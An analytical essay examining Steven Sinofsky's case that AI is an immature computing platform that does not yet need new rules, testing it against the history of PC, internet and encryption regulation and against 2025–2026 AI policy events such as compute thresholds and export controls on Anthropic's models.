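# Steven Sinofsky on AI as an early computing platform, too immature to regulate

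## What Sinofsky means by calling AI the next computing platform

Steven Sinofsky is an American software executive who ran Microsoft's Office business and then Windows. He left the company in 2012, shortly after Windows 8 launched. In his newsletter, Hardcore Software, he compares current technology with his memories of the personal computer industry. He is also a board partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), according to its profile page, *Steven Sinofsky*. The firm invests in AI companies, and new rules for AI would cost some of them money. That is a reason to check his account of the industry's history rather than trust it because he was there, though it doesn't refute anything he says.

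Since 2023, Sinofsky has argued that generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, code or other content, is at the early stage that the personal computer, the web and the smartphone once went through. He says nobody can foresee the uses or harms this early. He therefore argues that governments should apply existing laws to harms that actually occur, rather than write rules that bind a model's developer regardless of how people use the model.

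Sinofsky made his argument in response to an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI that President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (the 2023 executive order, from here on). The order required federal agencies to produce standards, guidelines and reports on AI in areas from biological weapons to civil rights. It also required developers of very large new models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025.

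Sinofsky published *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, still the fullest statement of his view, in Hardcore Software within days of the order's signing. He asked readers to imagine that government had regulated computing the same way in the 1970s. Officials might have limited microprocessor speeds for fear that fast arithmetic would put "math people" out of work, or capped the size of every company's database except IBM's, under rules that IBM had helped to write. He also objected to the use of an executive order. Presidents undo each other's orders on their first day in office, he wrote, which leaves engineers working as if under constant threat of a reorganization. Trump revoked this order on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after it was signed.

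### From "by no means certain" to the next platform

A platform is a technology on which other people build products. Windows is one, because thousands of companies sell programs that run on it, and the smartphone is another. A platform shift happens when software makers and users move from one dominant platform to the next. Calling AI a platform matters to the case against regulation because the most important uses of a platform tend to come from outsiders who have not started work yet. A lawmaker trying to list the dangers of a new platform is roughly like someone in 1977 trying to list what people would do with a PC.

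In 2023, Sinofsky wrote in Hardcore Software that he was "by no means certain" that AI was the next platform. He thought it might instead be a step toward something else, or a component that companies add to their existing products.

Sinofsky made a bolder argument in January 2025, just after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released an openly available model that by early accounts cost far less to build than its American rivals. In Hardcore Software's *DeepSeek Has Been Inevitable and Here's Why (History Tells Us)*, he fitted the release into a historical pattern. Established companies "scale up", with bigger machines and more capital, until somebody finds a way to "scale out", with many small, cheap machines. This is how mainframes gave way to minicomputers, then to PCs, then to phones. He dwells on AT&T, whose people treated internet technology as a toy in meetings with Microsoft and wanted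 to build the "information superhighway" by enlarging the phone network. Cisco, with far less money, delivered it on the internet's own protocols. Sinofsky saw the big American AI companies in AT&T's position and expected AI models to become cheap or free. He admitted that this was "all confirmation bias for me".

Sinofsky's prediction is hard to get wrong, because he added that if no Cisco of AI appeared, AI might go the way of the browser, with "a big company (or three)" bundling it for everybody. Those two outcomes are very different for anyone who hopes to build on AI. By June 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was worried about something like the second, and warned against companies "ceding value to a few models that eat everything they see". The technology writer John Battelle (2026) quoted the warning in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* and pointed out that Nadella's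 remedy would have firms rely on companies like Microsoft. If the model makers absorb whatever others build on their models, AI is less a platform than a very large product line. Sinofsky has an answer in the DeepSeek essay, where he describes the industry as cycles of platforms absorbing other people's technology. Windows did it with the browser, and Apple does it so often that developers have a name for it ("Sherlocking"), yet outsiders went on building for both. A platform can therefore absorb some of what others build and still be a platform, though it is unclear how much.

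In February 2026, investors were selling software shares because they believed language models would replace software companies. That month, in *Death of Software. Nah*, Sinofsky (2026) described a transition to "this next wave, generation, platform of computing". He also said that it "might look like previous transitions but really isn't". This is a large concession, because his argument relies on previous transitions, and he never explains it. He then draws lessons from three of them: the PC, online retail and streaming. In each, he says, what people expected to vanish survived or grew, and the change took much longer than enthusiasts had forecast. For example, people predicted that the PC would eliminate the data center, but a billion PCs then needed data centers to connect to.

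### AI as a layer of abstraction

Sinofsky explains the comparison most clearly in *From Typewriters to Transformers*, published in Hardcore Software in May 2025, where he calls AI "the next abstraction layer". In computing, abstraction means hiding lower-level work so that people can do more at a higher level.

Both of Sinofsky's main examples come from his time as a student. Computer science had separated from electrical engineering in the 1960s, but many universities still made its students learn physics and circuits. His university dropped the requirement, and some people argued that students like him would never truly understand computers, but they were still able to write software. His other example is the word processor. When he arrived at Cornell in 1983, the writing faculty worried that students who did not draft by hand might never learn to write, so they set up an experiment with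 a few Wang word processors. The experiment stopped mattering after Apple launched the Macintosh in January 1984 and students took to it. Sinofsky grants that people lose an old skill with each new layer. He could barely write cursive by college, for example. But he thinks the trade is good because people can do so much more.

Sinofsky told the Cornell story again in July 2026, in Hardcore Software's *Banning AI in Law School*, with some details changed. In the earlier version, he was among the few who used the Wang machines for everything. In the later one, he got a dean's permission to write on his own Osborne, a 25-pound portable computer. He also says he can find no evidence of a report from the experiment, so the story doesn't show how word processors affected student writing. But the later version shows more clearly how the faculty misjudged the way the work would change. They assumed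 students would write a draft on paper and then book a machine to type it up, but students composed at the screen, and there were never enough machines. This is a fair example of the failure of foresight that Sinofsky expects from regulators.

If AI is a tool, it is a mistake to talk about it as a kind of person, and Sinofsky has repeatedly objected to people doing so. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Sinofsky (2025) praised a paper of the same name by researchers at Apple, who gave "reasoning" models puzzles of rising difficulty and found that accuracy collapsed past a certain point. He summed up by saying that AI is not human and that anthropomorphizing it had been bad for AI. The models Apple tested are long out of date, but his point about language does not depend on them. In August 2026 he titled an essay on computer security *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*.

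The choice of words affects law because it seems natural to regulate the model when people speak of a model that deceives, but to hold the person responsible when they speak of someone using a program. Sinofsky took the second view in 2023, when he responded to the order's goal of harnessing AI for justice: "Technology does not do these things intrinsically. People do." He now calls hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, "supercharged AutoCorrect typos". Playing down AI in this way is often healthy, but it doesn't tell legislators what they need to know, which is whether the user or the developer is better placed to prevent a given harm.

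### Whether AI is just another tool

In a comment on the typewriter essay, a reader raised the obvious objection that earlier tools automated manual processes, while AI "potentially automates thinking itself". Students using a word processor, for example, still had to come up with their own ideas, even though it corrected their spelling.

Sinofsky wrote the law school essay after the University of Chicago Law School barred phones and laptops from first-year classes as part of its AI policy. He recalled that Harvard Law School had banned computers from exams in the early 1980s, for reasons that now look silly. He wrote in Hardcore Software that there is "some truth" in the claim that AI replaces the whole process of writing or analysis, but that people said precisely the same about the PC. Young bankers he knew in the 1980s thought their job was to ask good questions and that an intern could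 get the answers from a computer. Instead, the spreadsheet let bankers break a problem into a hundred variables and simulate thousands of questions, and modeling, he says, became "the new thinking".

That is a good reply to the fear that people will stop thinking, but it does less to show that AI is the same sort of thing as a spreadsheet. The banker chose the variables and wrote the formulas, and the program did the arithmetic the same way every time. Someone who asks a language model for an analysis may let the model choose the variables too. A second commenter under the May 2025 essay complained that a typewriter is reliable and AI is not. This objection is more damaging, because abstraction depends on reliability. Programmers can forget about transistors because transistors work reliably. Sinofsky compares the AI user to a carpenter with a nail gun, who still understands roofing. Yet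 he had written in 2023 that the smartest people in the industry lacked the tools to diagnose and repair AI's faults properly. Users therefore cannot safely forget about AI the way programmers forget about transistors.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, fit the comparison even less well. Sinofsky answers that an agent runs "as someone in an organization", so it is clear who is accountable. That may well settle whom a court should hold liable, but it does not help the employee foresee what the agent will do under his name. Sinofsky called agents "nascent" in July 2026, which already understates their ability. The strongest models, working as agents, now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

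### Whether AI is spreading too fast for the comparison

Earlier platforms spread slowly enough for people to have time to adjust. By Sinofsky's figures, makers sold about 1.8 million personal computers worldwide between 1977 and 1982. Generative AI had hundreds of millions of users by May 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

The 2023 executive order gave the speed of AI's advance as a reason to act, and Sinofsky disputed the premise. His weakest reply on speed, in Hardcore Software, was that however fast AI was moving, it was not matching the exponential rates of microprocessors under Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He gave no figures, and in the next paragraph he said that nobody had a reliable measure of AI's capabilities, let alone of how fast they were improving. If so, he could not know that AI was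 advancing more slowly than microprocessors had. People could measure the computing power used to train the leading models, and it had been growing severalfold each year, well ahead of Moore's law.

Sinofsky argued in the same essay that AI reached so many people so quickly because the microprocessor, the database and the internet were already in place. Anyone with a browser could try a chatbot on the day it came out, whereas hardly anyone in 1980 could have used a microprocessor. The speed of adoption therefore partly reflects the earlier platforms. Adoption is also only the start of a transition. Online retail looked imminent in 1995, but by his account Walmart stayed mostly ahead of Amazon until about 2005, and the whole change has taken "an entire professional career".

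Those replies hold up as economics, because businesses probably will take decades to reorganize around AI. For a regulator, however, the number of people exposed matters more than the pace of reorganization. A fault in a word processor in 1982 could reach a couple of million machines at most, while a fault in a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people almost at once. The Cornell story is awkward for Sinofsky here. He takes it to mean that officials should not hold a tool back until they have studied it, because their studies will not keep up. But if studies lag behind tools, evidence of harm will also tend to arrive after everyone has the tool, and he wants regulators to have that evidence before they write rules. Wide use also produces experience sooner, though, so the wait may be shorter than it was for the PC.

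### The argument in four steps

Sinofsky nowhere numbers his steps, but the 2023 essay contains four, and the later essays keep to them:

1. AI is a platform, or near enough to one that the history of earlier platforms is a guide.
2. Earlier platforms grew because government held back. Officials then, he writes, "regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have".
3. AI is too early for good rules. There were "no in-market products, and that means no in-market problems" on which to base any.
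4. Existing law covers the harms. He says there is "no use of AI that is not already covered by existing regulations".

The fourth step could be true even if AI were nothing like the PC. The first and third are harder to reconcile. In 2023 he favored waiting partly because he wasn't sure AI was a platform at all. Now he has far less doubt and the products are on the market, so the third step needs other support. By July 2026 he was relying on the burden of proof: "The ability to express concern does not replace the need to demonstrate harm." He would apply that principle to a mature technology as readily as to a new one, so unlike the claim that there are no products yet, it still applies as AI matures.

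## Whether earlier platforms grew because government held back

In the 2023 essay, Sinofsky makes his historical argument mainly through thought experiments about the 1970s. Besides the limits on microprocessor speed and database size, he imagines officials who fear an all-knowing network and cap the number of computers on it and the size and speed of packets, the small chunks in which the internet carries data. He argues that the database rules would protect IBM, because a newcomer would have to keep its databases small or follow rules so costly that it couldn't raise the money to compete. Sinofsky writes in Hardcore Software that "these are not fantasies", since plenty of people at the time would have liked such limits. He says officials were too optimistic to impose them and regulated only known problems.

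Sinofsky doesn't separate the claim that government regulated early computing lightly from the claim that computing flourished for that reason. The first could be true and the second false, for example if chips were getting cheaper so fast that the PC would have succeeded under heavier rules too.

### How lightly government regulated early computing

The federal government didn't cap the speed of chips sold in the United States or make companies get approval for a spreadsheet, but it did write milder rules in the same areas. Under export controls, manufacturers needed a license to sell computers above a certain performance limit to some countries. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4 exceeded that limit, and Apple ran an advertisement boasting that the government had classified a personal computer as a weapon. The government had to keep raising the limit as ordinary computers reached it.

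At home, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and telephones, limited radio interference from personal computers. Tandy stopped selling the TRS-80 Model I, one of the most popular early PCs, in 1981 because the computer could not meet the limits. Congress also regulated databases. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 let people dispute errors in their credit bureau files, and the Privacy Act of 1974 gave them similar rights over federal records. Both laws arose from fear of computerized data banks, but they governed what owners did with the records and did not limit the size of a database.

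Most of this fits Sinofsky's principle, since radio interference and false credit files were already known problems. His account of the period is roughly right if "held back" means officials wrote narrow rules rather than none.

Sinofsky's best evidence comes from the 1990s. In July 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which said that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online business, and that any necessary laws should be predictable, minimal and simple. Congress followed in 1998 with a moratorium on new taxes on internet access. This deliberate restraint probably helped, but Amazon and eBay had both opened in 1995, so the framework protected a boom that was already under way.

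### What government did besides hold back

Government also paid for much of the early internet. ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded the ARPANET, which began running in 1969, and later the protocols the internet still uses. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the main national network from the mid-1980s until 1995. An NSF-funded center at the University of Illinois developed Mosaic, the browser that made the web popular.

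Sinofsky acknowledges that government agencies built new technologies. Some free-market writers think people overstate the agencies' role, and one on the blog Technology Liberation Front argues that America's leading digital companies did not result from "intentional design or bureaucratic initiatives". This claim is fair for the companies but not for the protocols they relied on. The NSF's history does support Sinofsky in one respect, because the agency barred most commercial traffic from its network, and internet business grew rapidly as the agency withdrew.

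The telephone rules are harder to reconcile with his account. AT&T once forbade its customers to attach equipment that it had not supplied. In 1968 the FCC ruled in the case of the Carterfone, a device that connected a two-way radio to a telephone, that customers could attach anything that did not harm the network. AT&T then made them rent a protective device to connect between their equipment and the network. In the 1970s the FCC replaced that requirement with technical standards, and any company that met them could sell a modem for customers to plug directly into a phone jack.

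In 1980 the FCC distinguished "basic" service, which carried signals, from "enhanced" services, which processed information sent over the line. It left enhanced services unregulated, but it made phone companies sell basic service to outside companies on the same terms as to their own enhanced businesses. It also exempted those outside companies from the per-minute fees that long-distance carriers paid to local phone companies. An internet provider in 1995 could therefore rent ordinary phone lines at a flat rate, and many of its customers could stay online all evening for the price of one local call, while callers in much of Europe paid by the minute.

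The FCC left the small companies alone and regulated the large one heavily. Sinofsky likes to tell how Cisco delivered the internet while AT&T dismissed it as a toy, but Cisco's customers could run it over the phone companies' wires partly because regulators had opened them. He could fairly answer that AT&T's monopoly was a well-known problem. That would preserve his principle, but "government held back" is still a poor description of how the network became open.

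Congress wrote another helpful rule in 1996. The year before, a New York court had ruled that Prodigy, an online service, counted as the publisher of a user's allegedly defamatory post because it moderated its message boards. CompuServe, which did not moderate, had won a similar case in 1991. Moderating a site therefore increased a company's legal risk. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act fixed this by providing that a website is not the publisher of what its users post, and that it may remove material in good faith without becoming liable. Sites could then carry reviews and videos from millions of strangers without checking each one. But people defamed by a post could sue only its author, whom they often could not find. This history is awkward for Sinofsky because the threat came from existing law, and Congress removed it by writing a new law for a new technology.

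### The antitrust cases

In the 1970s the government was trying to break up IBM, the company that Sinofsky imagines writing the rules. The Justice Department sued IBM for monopolization in 1969 and dropped the case in 1982. IBM also began to price its software separately from its hardware in 1969, which gave independent software companies a market, although historians disagree about how much the lawsuit influenced that decision.

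In 1998, the Justice Department and a group of states accused Microsoft of using Windows to crush Netscape, a rival browser company. A judge ordered Microsoft broken up in 2000. An appeals court threw out that order the next year but agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly. A later settlement freed PC makers to promote rival software and made Microsoft disclose technical information that its rivals needed.

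Sinofsky was a Microsoft executive throughout this period. In a June 2025 interview, summarized in TBPN Digest's *Steven Sinofsky on Microsoft's antitrust era, Apple's AI talent problem* (2025), he argued that antitrust pressure affected daily work less than people think because the legal process moved so slowly. Microsoft would work for months on a screen the European Union required to let Windows users choose a browser, and then EU officials would leave for a twelve-week summer recess. He thought Microsoft's habit of putting Windows at the center of every product decision did more damage. He blamed antitrust pressure for the habit but also called the damage self-inflicted.

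That is mild testimony from someone who thinks regulation stifles innovation. It suggests that a large technology company can tolerate a good deal of regulation, though smaller companies might not. This doesn't directly contradict his view, because he objects mainly to rules that come before the products, and antitrust cases come after a company has become dominant.

### Whether restraint was the cause

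Nobody can test how American computing would have grown under stricter rules in the 1970s. Falling chip prices, military purchases and a large domestic market also helped it grow, and Sinofsky does not try to separate their effects from those of light regulation.

Ian Betteridge, a technology writer whose reply to the 2023 essay appears in Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I*, pointed out that hardly any field of research is completely unregulated, and gave nuclear research as an example of a regulated one. Sinofsky uses nuclear power to argue against regulation, blaming government for leaving the country with many warheads and few power plants.

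Biotechnology is a better test, because officials regulated it early and it still flourished. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health restricted experiments that moved genes between organisms, before those experiments had hurt anybody. It loosened the rules as the experiments proved less dangerous than scientists had feared. Genentech, the first big company in the field, started the same year. The comparison is imperfect because the restrictions formally bound only researchers with federal money.

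### Encryption, where government did not hold back

If computing flourished because government held back, then encryption, the part of computing that government tried hardest to control, should have suffered. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Sinofsky uses it as his main example of government control going wrong.

Until 1996 the United States classified encryption tools as munitions and limited the length of the keys in exported products. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. The usual export limit in the early 1990s was 40 bits, which allows about a trillion keys, while 128 bits allow roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape therefore sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in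 eight days by trying keys on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

New America's *Lessons From the Crypto Wars* recounts that many companies sold weakened products overseas or stayed out of foreign markets, and that experts in the mid-1990s projected losses in the billions of dollars. Meanwhile, foreign programmers wrote their own strong encryption. The damage continued after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

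The government also tried to shape encryption at home. In 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting phone calls. The government would split each chip's secret key between two agencies, and investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen in. Whitfield Diffie and Susan Landau explain in *Privacy on the Line* that the government relied on its power to set standards. It did not ban other encryption. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data that identified the chip to investigators, and so keep the encryption while disabling the wiretap. Few people outside government bought the chip.

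Software companies lobbied against the export rules, and Bill Gates was among those who pressed for change, according to *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars* (Pessimists Archive). By about 2000 the administration had relaxed them and given up on controlling encryption at home, as *Regulating Contested Reality* (Technology's Stories) also records.

This is strong evidence, in Sinofsky's favor, that a badly designed control can weaken security and reduce sales without keeping the technology from anyone. He goes further and says secure online commerce might not exist if the government had not backed down. For that to happen, officials would also have had to win the fight over domestic encryption. Americans could use strong encryption at home while the export controls were in force, and online shopping grew quickly during that time.

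### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national, even an employee working in the United States, access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then shut both models off for everyone. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that officials told the company they had learned of a way around the safeguards that kept Fable's users from the hacking abilities of Mythos, the model underneath it. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and would get similar help from rival models still on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

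*Because We Can* (Weeraman, 2026) traces the order to the old encryption doctrine, under which showing source code to a foreigner counted as exporting it. As with encryption, comparable technology was available elsewhere, if Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5. But encryption code was short enough that protesters printed it on T-shirts, while Anthropic's models run on servers the company controls, so a single letter could take them offline within hours.

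The department relented quickly, allowing Mythos 5 to return for a list of approved organizations on June 26 after Anthropic promised to work with the government on protocols and releases (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30 (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). A Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review, according to S&P Global (2026).

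In the months that followed, Sinofsky published two posts on government intervention. The first, on July 23, concerned distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that a day earlier the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said that the Chinese company Moonshot built its K3 model by distilling Fable on an industrial scale. In his post, *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*, Sinofsky called the arguments for government intervention "short-sighted and technically weak". Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives him some support, since it describes distillation as standard industry practice, though the big AI companies' terms generally forbid customers to build competing models this way.

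The PC industry also grew through imitation. Compaq and others reproduced the behavior of IBM's built-in software in their own code, which was legal as long as they did not copy IBM's. That precedent supports leaving distillation alone, but it has little bearing on the fake accounts that the White House accused Chinese companies of using.

In the summary of his second post, *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, published on September 29, Sinofsky writes that the US government has a history of controlling technology and also abusing it, and he gives encryption as an example. The issue came up again in December 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the government wanted to oversee leading AI companies' work on cryptography (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography*).

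Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, drew the opposite lesson from June. In *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, he told Nolan (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent security risk but had no tool except export control. Officials had also pressed OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 models, through a different process and with no published standard for either company. Smith called this "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and said that businesses could not plan around it. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by October he was calling for such rules and complaining that washing machines faced more of them than AI did.

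Smith has the stronger argument on one point. Washington pulled two AI models off the market without a general licensing law. Sinofsky could answer that large companies always welcome rules, as he says IBM would have welcomed rules for the PC. But Anthropic, which lost its newest products for more than two weeks, also said that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear process set out in statute.

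## Whether AI is too immature for good rules

Sinofsky argues against rules for AI like those for washing machines, because washing machines are a mature product and AI is nowhere near that stage. In 2023 he wrote in Hardcore Software that AI was about as mature as the PC of 1990, with "no networking, no USB, 2MB RAM, and so on", and that, like that PC, it hardly worked as intended.

His case against early rules builds on this comparison. When a technology is so young, even the best engineers can't reliably diagnose or repair its faults, so they can't comply with a law that requires repairs. Nobody can list the uses and harms in advance either, because people discover them by using products. Officials who write rules anyway have to base them on features they can already see, such as the size of today's systems, and engineers soon make those features irrelevant.

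Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Engineers might be unable to fix a fault even if anyone could foresee the harm it would cause, and officials might foresee a harm correctly and still write a bad rule about it.

### Lessons from the PC of 1990

Sinofsky says that if a law in 1990 had required companies to certify their programs as "bug free", anyone in the field would have laughed, because nobody knew how to write such programs. He thinks an order that AI must never hallucinate would be just as futile. He also imagines a law of that time requiring companies to send out security patches, when most PCs had no connection to receive them and patching was "a hit-or-miss activity at best". The European Union did pass a law requiring security updates, but only in 2024, when automatic updates had been routine for years.

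The patching example is good. The hallucination example is less fair, because the 2023 executive order called for guidelines, tests and reports and contained no such command. Immaturity is a strong argument against rules that require a result, but a much weaker one against rules that require disclosure. Microsoft could not have certified Word as free of bugs in 1990, but it could have handed over its list of known bugs.

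Sinofsky's example of doing things in the right order is Trustworthy Computing, Microsoft's program to make its products secure. He dates it to 2000, but Bill Gates announced it in a memo to staff in January 2002. By then the PC was about twenty years old, and Microsoft had learned from experience what went wrong. In 2001, for example, the Code Red and Nimda worms had spread through its server software. After the memo, Microsoft stopped work on Windows for about two months so its programmers could study security and search the code for flaws. Sinofsky says the company could build sensible limits into Windows and Office because it was dealing with "known behaviors and problems".

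But some of those problems had long been known. A virus that spread through Word documents appeared in 1995. Melissa in 1999 and ILOVEYOU in 2000 spread through Outlook, part of the Office business where Sinofsky was by then an executive, and ILOVEYOU reached millions of computers. Microsoft eventually acted without a law, which supports his case. But the Gates memo came about seven years after the first Word virus, and viruses harmed Microsoft's customers in the meantime.

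### The threshold of 10²⁶ operations

Sinofsky's best example is the order's reporting threshold. The order required developers to report on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. When he read this, he wrote, his first thought was "where the heck did this come from?"

The number refers to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is:

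training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that the model learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are used to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with one trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the reporting threshold of 10²⁶. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁶, and its developer would have to report it. The threshold is arbitrary, since the extra two trillion tokens are unlikely to make the model dangerous, but speed limits are arbitrary in the same way.

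Sinofsky's more serious complaint is that programmers can get around any fixed limit. He imagines officials capping the first spreadsheets at 255 rows, a number that came from the hardware of the day and was out of date within five years. Parameter counts have become outdated in a similar way. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, had a trillion parameters but used only 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so by the same formula it needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the figure for the model above. Moonshot presumably chose this design to save money rather than to avoid an American reporting rule, but it lowers the operation count either way.

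The threshold also becomes outdated as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that rate held for the three years after the order, a capability that needed 10²⁶ operations at the start would need about 5 × 10²³ by the end, roughly a two-hundredth of the threshold.

Anthropic has since provided evidence that this matters in practice. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by earning rewards, according to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).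 A commenter there pointed out that "most" allows for the largest Claude models to have exceeded the threshold. Even so, a rule fixed at 10²⁶ would have missed most of the models that one of the leading developers released that year.

A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them, ordinary models may eventually cross it. The law firm Orrick warned of this in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), about a state law that uses the same number. Lowering the threshold to keep up with efficiency would make this happen sooner. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, objected in November 2026 that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ would burden smaller developers. He put the leading models near 10²⁷, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).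 Four days later Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. If well-connected outsiders can't tell how much compute the leading models used, that is an argument for making developers report it.

Other measures have the same weakness. Kaplan was responding to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had suggested that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's counterexample, in which three successive Claude models (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its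 own risks. Sinofsky had written in 2023 that all a hard-coded limit does is "force innovation in another direction". Kaplan, who wants to pace AI development, came to much the same view about this limit.

### What the order did with the number

Sinofsky quotes the numbers but leaves out the sentence that introduces them. Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models and computing clusters developers had to report, and to update those definitions "as needed on a regular basis". Sinofsky compares the numbers to assumptions hard-coded into software, but they were more like default settings, because they applied only until the secretary had issued the definitions.

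They did not cap the size of models either, since a developer could train as large a model as it liked if it told the government about the training, its security measures and the results of its safety tests. Capping spreadsheets at 255 rows would have been far more harmful than requiring the sellers of larger ones to file a report. Ben Thompson, who endorsed Sinofsky's essay that week in Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, wrote that companies could exceed the limits if they were "registered and approved", but the order required no approval.

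Sinofsky could reply that a promise to update a rule is worth little if nobody keeps it. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its own definition, which raised the networking speed for a large computing cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second but kept the 10²⁶ threshold. It had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order four months later. In California, officials must recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Legislators would then have to act for the definition to change. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a threshold updated promptly every year would still be up to six times too high by the next update.

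Sinofsky is therefore right that the number was a poor one, and probably right that any such number will be. But that isn't a reason to leave the reporting rule out of the order, because the rule took little effort to follow and the people who wrote it expected to change the number.

### Whether there were products and problems in 2023

Sinofsky's claim that there were "no in-market products" was wrong when he made it. ChatGPT had been available for eleven months, and he had referred to AI products "just in market less than a year" one paragraph earlier. Thompson quoted the claim with full approval in an article that also said OpenAI was earning real revenue from ChatGPT.

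AI had also caused problems. In June 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. That September, parents in the Spanish town of Almendralejo found that boys had used an app to make fake nude pictures of more than twenty local girls. Sinofsky could answer that existing law already covered both cases, but that argument would not depend on AI being immature. On the most charitable reading, he meant the gravest harms on the order's list, such as help with biological weapons, which had not occurred.

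The comparison with 1990 was a good one for reach, if not for products. About 15% of American households had a computer in 1989, according to the Census Bureau, and 18% of American adults had tried ChatGPT by July 2023, according to the Pew Research Center. Pew's figure rose to 34% by early 2025, a share similar to the one household computers reached in 1997. These figures compare different things, since trying a chatbot is much easier than buying a computer, but they suggest that AI spread as far in less than two years as the PC did in about eight. OpenAI was counting 1.2 billion ChatGPT users by December 2026. Radar Digital reports that critics have questioned that count, but even half as many people would be a very large market.

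### How long "yet" lasts

In July 2026, a16z published an interview with Sinofsky titled *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*. According to a16z's summary, he argued that governments were rushing to regulate AI "before they fully understand the technology". The "yet" in the title implies that a time for rules may come. But full understanding can't be the test for when to regulate, because no government fully understands even the PC.

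A year earlier, Sinofsky and two of the firm's partners had discussed whether AI had reached its "Windows 3.1" stage or was still in the "earliest innings" (Acharya, Sinofsky and Torenberg, 2025, *Where We Are in the AI Cycle*). Windows 3.1 came out in 1992 and helped make Windows the standard on office PCs. If AI in 2023 was where the PC had been in 1990, and AI in 2025 was where the PC had been in 1992, then AI was developing at the same rate as the PC, and its equivalent of Trustworthy Computing would arrive in 2035. Going by the adoption figures, it would come much sooner. Sinofsky gives no date, and the comparison is too loose to supply one.

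Sinofsky's 2023 essay contains two possible tests of maturity, which now give different answers. Much of AI is mature if that means people know its problems from experience. But engineers still can't reliably stop a model from making things up, so AI is immature if they must also be able to fix the problems. Sinofsky would need to say which test he means. The Trustworthy Computing story supports the first, since Microsoft did not wait until it could write software without security flaws before acting.

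Immaturity also probably doesn't explain all of Sinofsky's objections. The blogger at Pixel Envy, commenting on the essay, noted that "AI" covers facial recognition and self-driving cars as well as chatbots. Sinofsky called image recognition a "decade old technology" in 2023, yet he complained that official concern about its fairness had held back its use in homes and shops. He would presumably oppose many rules even for mature AI.

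### Whether officials can foresee the harms

Thompson defends waiting to regulate with a story from 2007. An interviewer asked Bill Gates and Steve Jobs what a pocket device would do in five years. Gates gave a list, and Jobs said he didn't know, because five years earlier he wouldn't have thought of putting maps on a phone. Thompson wants regulators to be as humble as Jobs and to treat oversight as "best applied after the invention".

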